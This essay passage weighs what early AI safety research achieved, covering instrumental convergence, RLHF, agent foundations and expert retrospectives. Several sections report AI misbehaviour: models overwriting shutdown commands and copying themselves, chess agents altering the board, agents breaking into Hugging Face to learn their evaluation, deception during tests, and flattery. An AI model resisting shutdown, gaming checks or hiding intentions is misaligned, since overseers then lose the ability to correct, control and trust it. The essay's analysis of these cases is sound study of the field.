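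Szilárd's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, written with Einstein, shows how easily people overestimate the influence of a warning like this. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the lesson that such warnings mainly speed up dangerous technology. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb project by 1942, and Einstein later regretted signing. But MIRI reports Grace's finding that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project. *Are you really in a race?* still makes the fair point that AI companies that justify their speed by pointing to China should find out whether their rivals are really racing.

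If the safety field grows by 21% a year until powerful AI arrives, about a third of all its work falls in the last two years. If advocates brought AI forward by two years, the field lost that third. But a field that starts two years later, with the same number of people and the same growth, also does a third less work. By this reckoning, the advocates did more good than harm if they brought safety research forward by more years than they brought AI forward. Without them, a safety field would probably have appeared by 2023, when ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore, so they may have brought safety research forward by ten years or more. They are unlikely to have brought AI forward by as much, since many of the necessary ideas and chips came from people with no interest in their arguments.

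This favours the advocates, but the calculation is rough. Newcomers often joined because AI was improving, so an early start may have added fewer people than assumed. A faster race also leaves governments less time, which the calculation leaves out, and it may make companies less careful.

Advocates who joined the companies can answer that somebody had to work on safety there. In McAleese's list, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI employ about 85 of the 600 technical researchers, though a reader thought DeepMind's figure was too low. Researchers there can study the strongest models before anybody else, but it is harder for them to judge whether their companies should be building those models. Pollack, whose objection had stopped Berg's experiment, told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away his own concerns if his work had been at stake. He described a "shade" that comes over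 people's eyes, and Berg also blamed self-interest. At Asilomar, most scientists agreed that recombinant DNA might be dangerous, but many thought their own experiments were safe.

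## What the early research turned out to be worth

Ten years on, people who did the early work and people who doubted it have both published verdicts. They disagree partly because "premature" can mean three things in hindsight. A critic may be asking any of these questions:

- Was the work a reasonable choice, given what people knew when they began it?
- Did anybody use the results later?
- Would the same results have appeared in time without it?

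MIRI's work on logical induction was a reasonable long shot, since even Dewey, who doubted that such theory would help, wanted MIRI to continue. Nobody seems to have used the result to build or check a real AI system. But it would probably not have appeared without MIRI, because mathematicians had left the problem unsolved for more than 60 years.

The hardest question to answer is whether a result would have appeared anyway, because nobody can rerun history. In 2021 a Less Wrong reader asked whether Karnofsky had been right not to recommend the Singularity Institute nine years earlier, judging by what it had achieved without GiveWell's support. The reader admitted that this was not a perfect experiment. It doesn't show what the institute would have achieved with the recommendation.

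### Machines that resist being switched off

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to want the same few things. A machine that designs bridges and one that composes music will both do better if they stay switched on, keep their current goals and get more computing power. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it became central to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

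Researchers now test language models for the drive toward self-preservation that early AI safety work described. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Omohundro and Bostrom, and tests for the bias by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, starts from a list of drives that includes self-protection and acquiring resources.

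*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models working through maths problems were told to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, discusses similar experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, and mentions agents that tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin thinks these results are due to instrumental convergence, not a survival instinct.

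Others doubt that the models behaved this way for Omohundro's reasons. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that the models may have had conflicting instructions and guessed wrongly which mattered more. Jamie Bernardi suggested another explanation in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews that the research group FAR AI published in 2024. If an AI seeks power, he said, it may have learned to do so from people. The early writing might then have contributed to the behaviour it warned about, since models learn from text that includes decades of stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

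In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues also proved a version of the general argument, showing that in environments with certain symmetries, the best way to pursue most goals involves gaining power. But developers don't pick goals at random, as Garfinkel had pointed out with his example of aeroplane windows, and people are still debating the argument in works such as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

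Recent papers cite Omohundro and Bostrom, but that alone doesn't show that the early writing led to the experiments, because scholars often have an idea themselves and only then look up who had it first. The design of the experiments is better evidence, since few people would interrupt a maths exercise to see whether a program lets itself be switched off unless they already suspected that it might not. Without the early writing, engineers would probably have discovered the problem when some agent ignored an order to stop, so the writing may have brought this research forward by a few years. By 2026 researchers were measuring how often agents do such things, as *Instrumental Choices* (2026) does, and citing the objection by Rajamanoharan and Nanda alongside the original experiment.

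### Cheating and pretending

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the worry about reward hacking into mainstream machine learning, drawing on papers from MIRI and Bostrom's institute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces other problems in that paper to similar origins. It relates unwanted side effects to Bostrom's paperclip factory, and scalable oversight to the question of how anyone could supervise a superintelligence.

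In one experiment, researchers asked AI agents to play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The agents occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. *Lessons from a Chimp* discusses this behaviour under power-seeking, but it looks at least as much like ordinary cheating. Engineers would have noticed such cheating without any theory, because a program that cheats isn't doing its job. The early writers supplied a name for this kind of failure and a reason to expect it in more capable systems.

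They may also have explained it wrongly. In the FAR AI interviews, Turner criticised Bostrom for treating reward maximisation as an inherent result of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a reward makes whatever the program just did more likely, but that doesn't necessarily make reward the program's goal. A child praised for a tidy room may come to like tidy rooms, or may learn to push everything under the bed. Turner said some programs may act on something closely tied to the reward, and that we have to look to find out which ones do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how their evaluation worked seem to have done this, so Bostrom's prediction fits some systems even if his reason was too general.

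The early writing probably mattered most for the problem of AIs that hide their intentions. Engineers would notice nothing wrong with a machine that behaves well only during tests, so somebody has to think of the possibility first. Bostrom had done so when he described the treacherous turn. Safety researchers later worked out how it might happen in a trained system: training might produce a program with its own goal, which might then do what its trainers want only so that they don't change it. In *What just happened?*, a series of essays on the history of the field, Richard Ngo (2026) calls the idea that a trained program might have its own goals so important that people now forget how new it was. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, belongs to the community he is praising, but few machine-learning researchers were discussing such ideas in 2014.

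Having the idea first may also lead people to see what they expect to see. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming AI with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language, when hopeful experimenters read too much into the animals' signs. A researcher who has spent ten years expecting AIs to deceive people may mistake a confused answer for a deceptive one.

### Learning from people's preferences

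AI companies have made more use of learning from people's preferences than of anything else the early safety community worked on. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) showed that this could be cheap. For some tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough, which took a person about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. Amodei, Christiano and DeepMind's Legg were among those who wrote it. Christiano had been active on Less Wrong since 2010, and Legg had been an early commenter there.

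*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) treats it as one of four papers that did the most to define technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. The other three, from 2021 and 2022, are about making language models helpful and harmless or making them follow instructions. The choice rested partly on expert judgement, but each paper had more than 1,000 citations.

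The basic idea came from outside the safety community. The 2017 paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it also cites several earlier papers by academics who had trained programs on human approval or preferences for other reasons. In one of these systems, TAMER, a person shapes a program's behaviour by signalling approval or disapproval. Christiano and his co-authors made the approach work with modern neural networks, and people from the same circle kept working on it until it was ready for language models. Their worries about AI gave them a motive to do this, but the theory of friendliness contributed little to the technique.

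Someone would almost certainly have combined neural networks with human feedback eventually, since companies needed a way to make their models useful. People disagree about how much would have changed if this had happened later. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. That finding shows that the method was powerful, but not how much of ChatGPT's popularity depended on it.

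The two men were arguing about whether safety researchers had sped up AI, but their argument also affects how much credit the early work deserves. The more ChatGPT depended on human feedback, the more credit the safety community can claim for shaping today's AI, and the stronger the charge that it helped to start the race.

Ngo also thinks this work hardly differed from what a far-sighted person who cared only about building powerful AI would have done. That is a fair objection to calling it a triumph of safety research. But a method can be useful both for safety and for building powerful AI, and a chatbot trained only on internet text would be less polite and less likely to follow its makers' rules. It seems reasonable to credit the early researchers with developing a useful safety method a few years before it would otherwise have appeared.

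### What researchers left behind

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the usual name for the kind of theory MIRI pursued, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Work on understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while work on defending models, limiting what they can do and studying how they might cause harm grew from 18% to 60% as companies released chatbots to the public.

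These percentages exaggerate the decline. The 2020 figures are exactly what six and 19 papers out of 34 would give, and *Whose Safety?* warns that the shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers. If researchers published 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6% would also be six papers. So the amount of theory may be about the same as before, while other work has grown a great deal. The counts may also miss some theory, because MIRI stopped publishing most of its results in 2018 and many theorists write on internet forums instead of in journals.

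Even some of the people who created agent foundations expect little from it. One of them, whose early work provided the main result for a well-known paper on how programs could cooperate, commented on Ngo's first essay that the field has little connection with the AIs people are developing now. The commenter called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and did not want to oversell it. This opinion carries more weight than it would from a rival because the commenter has reason to be proud of the work.

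Ngo thinks researchers should have kept working on agent foundations. He argues that it is the only part of the field that still consistently looks for deep scientific insight, and that a theory of agents might help people align neural networks, even though nobody will use it to build an AI from scratch. To critics who think intelligence is too messy for an elegant theory, he answers that people could have said the same about physics before Newton or about life before Darwin. But Newton's and Darwin's theories succeeded, while many other elegant theories of messy things failed and are now mostly forgotten.

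Ngo's readers also argued about the steam engine, which one of them said had come more than a century before thermodynamics. On this view, engineers have to build something before scientists have anything to explain. Another reader replied that James Watt had depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, which showed that boiling water absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any hotter. This helped Watt see why the old engines wasted so much fuel. The reply is a good defence of research that comes before the finished machine, but it helps MIRI less than it seems to, because Black could measure what happened when he boiled water and MIRI's theorists had nothing comparable to measure.

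Researchers have also dropped some of the early worries. The 2026 essay *How hard a problem is alignment?* explains why certain concerns don't apply to language models, and reports that progress in aligning them has made its author less pessimistic over the past five years. The author still guesses that the work is only 10% to 20% done and is going too slowly to finish in time. A dropped worry may become relevant again if the next kind of AI works differently.

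### Verdicts from inside the field

FAR AI interviewed 17 safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. Four made the same complaint about the research itself, and two of them mentioned MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that "the theory-only projects of the past did not work that well" and that current ones would not either.

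Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, defended the theorists. He said they did most of this work before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all experimental. He and Garriga-Alonso could both be right, since Hubinger was defending the decision to work on theory at the time and Garriga-Alonso was judging the results.

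Hubinger's defence is better for 2012 than for 2017. By 2017, Christiano and his colleagues were running the preference experiments whose results later carried over to language models, so people could do experiments as well as theory. Few could have known then which experiments would remain useful.

These interviews are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view was. The interviewer chose people partly for diversity and partly because they were easy to reach, and everyone took the danger of AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, which matters because several interviewees criticised it. The interviewer also counted a view only when somebody raised it, so the other eight didn't necessarily disagree with the nine.

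Three people thought the movement had made a mistake by neglecting governments and the public because its members assumed only a technical solution could work. Holly Elmore suspected they wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. If these critics are right, the early researchers started at a reasonable time but chose the wrong subject. But policy would also have been hard to work on in 2012, when few politicians would have agreed to a meeting about superintelligence.

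In 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Muehlhauser asked Anthropic's Claude to assess three early texts, by Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom, and the 2013 conversation he had taken part in himself. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) reports the results. He summarised the result for both Yudkowsky's text and Bostrom's book as "the shape of the problem mostly right" and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. Some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, though in AIs unlike the ones he expected. Claude's main finding about the 2013 conversation was that Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person there.

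This summary matches what happened to the ideas about shutdown and deception, but the method was weak. Muehlhauser did not check Claude's assessments. Claude's training data already covered how things had turned out, so it could easily find a match for a vague prediction. Claude is also a product of the company that Amodei, another participant in the conversation, went on to found. Most importantly, Muehlhauser did not have Claude grade the sceptics' texts in the same way. Brooks's 2014 essay would do badly on the technology, but Garfinkel's preference for gradual change might do better than *Superintelligence*.

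Ngo thinks the early community's ideas about AGI predicted events far better than the standard thinking in machine learning. He recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met saw the company's AGI mission as an eccentricity. But he also thinks the community treated informal arguments as much more decisive than they were. Ngo acknowledges that Christiano's forecast of a gradual takeoff has done better than Yudkowsky's. One of his readers thought that Christiano's and Amodei's views had turned out better than anybody else's. Ngo replied that the two were right about how people would build AI, but that this didn't show that their plan for making it safe was good.

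### A journalist's retraction

Dylan Matthews, the journalist whose regrets prompted henryaj's essay, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was alarmed to find most people talking about AI risk. He feared that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people, and he argued this in an article for Vox. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) called his earlier view extremely obviously wrong.

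Like Karnofsky before him, he had mistakenly taken the silence of institutions as evidence that AI was not a big deal. If it were, he had reasoned, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had assumed, or less interested in doing it. He has much more trust in the people who worried early, and mentions that two forecasters from their circle, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Wildeford had argued in 2013 against donating to unproven causes.

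Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, and he judges the early worriers partly by the ones who became famous, such as Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. But his main claim is only that they were right to take seriously the possibility that AI would soon matter enormously, and that he was wrong to dismiss it. That claim concerns their forecasts and career choices, and it leaves open whether their research made anybody safer.

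A sceptic in the comments focused on this gap. Films such as *The Terminator* had already made the danger familiar, the sceptic wrote, and companies would have studied their models anyway because customers don't want a black box. The sceptic could not name a breakthrough by MIRI in 25 years or by Redwood Research, a newer safety organisation, in five. Another reader pointed to an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, which is easy and doesn't tell you much.

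The sceptic was right that nobody can point to a prevented catastrophe. One reply was that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause one, so nobody could have prevented one. This is reasonable, but it leaves the strongest claim for the early work untested. The point about customers is weaker, since people have bought many black-box systems, and the companies that sell them have only a limited reason to find out how they work.

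Hindsight can distort these judgements in both directions. AI now seems to be everywhere, which can make it look as if any sensible person should have seen it coming in 2015. In 2020 Gwern raised a better question about the theory that larger neural networks and more computing power would be enough. He called the theory an "extreme fringe lunatic theory" that had turned out to be correct, and asked whether everyone else had been wrong for good reasons, like the Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Greek astronomers reasoned that if the Earth moved, the stars should seem to shift during the year. They could not see any shift because the stars were too far away, which they had no way of knowing.

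It may be too early to fault the theorists of 2014 for not foreseeing that their mathematics would not fit language models. Daniel Filan told FAR AI's interviewer that many people had recently expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Expecting it to resemble a language model might be the same mistake, in which case people may have to revise their verdicts on the early theory.

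### Starting with the AI of 2010

MIRI could have studied existing AI systems instead of the kind it expected. In a 2020 discussion on Less Wrong, one commenter worried that much safety work would help to make a hypothetical kind of AI safe but not the kind that people were building. Another replied by imagining a tiny organisation founded around 2010 to work out how to align much larger versions of that year's best systems, and asked whether it would have achieved more than MIRI.

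The commenter expected many early successes to turn out to be dead ends, but thought concrete results might have attracted money and talented people, who could have moved to deep learning once it began to overtake other methods. The commenter also thought the group's attachment to old methods might have made it a laughing stock by 2015, or that it might have been too set in its ways to change and left no room for anyone else to do better. Or it might have attracted a hostile takeover, as the commenter believed had happened in nanotechnology. By this account, money arrived there so early that established scientists pushed out Eric Drexler, the field's founder, and spent the money on ordinary materials science that they called nanotechnology.

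Someone else suggested that the group could have made test datasets. ImageNet, the set of labelled pictures used in the contest that a neural network won in 2012, outlasted the methods that people first tried on it. A similar dataset of human preferences might have lasted just as well, and very few existed even in 2020.

The most useful thing an AI safety group could have done in the early 2010s was probably to study how people's judgements can mislead a machine, focusing less on the machine itself. The programs of 2010 relied heavily on rules and features that people had written by hand, so a proof about how one of them worked would have been of little use ten years later. But search engines were already learning from what users clicked on. A group that studied how such a system comes to favour misleading headlines could have learned something that still applies to chatbots, which may flatter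 people because people reward flattery.

MIRI's theorists also wanted results that did not depend on one kind of machine, but they looked for them in mathematics, while the imaginary group could have looked for lasting facts about human judgement. The imaginary group's plan looks better in hindsight, but hindsight also makes it easy to give that group the right idea, and a real group in 2010 might have spent its first five years on expert systems.
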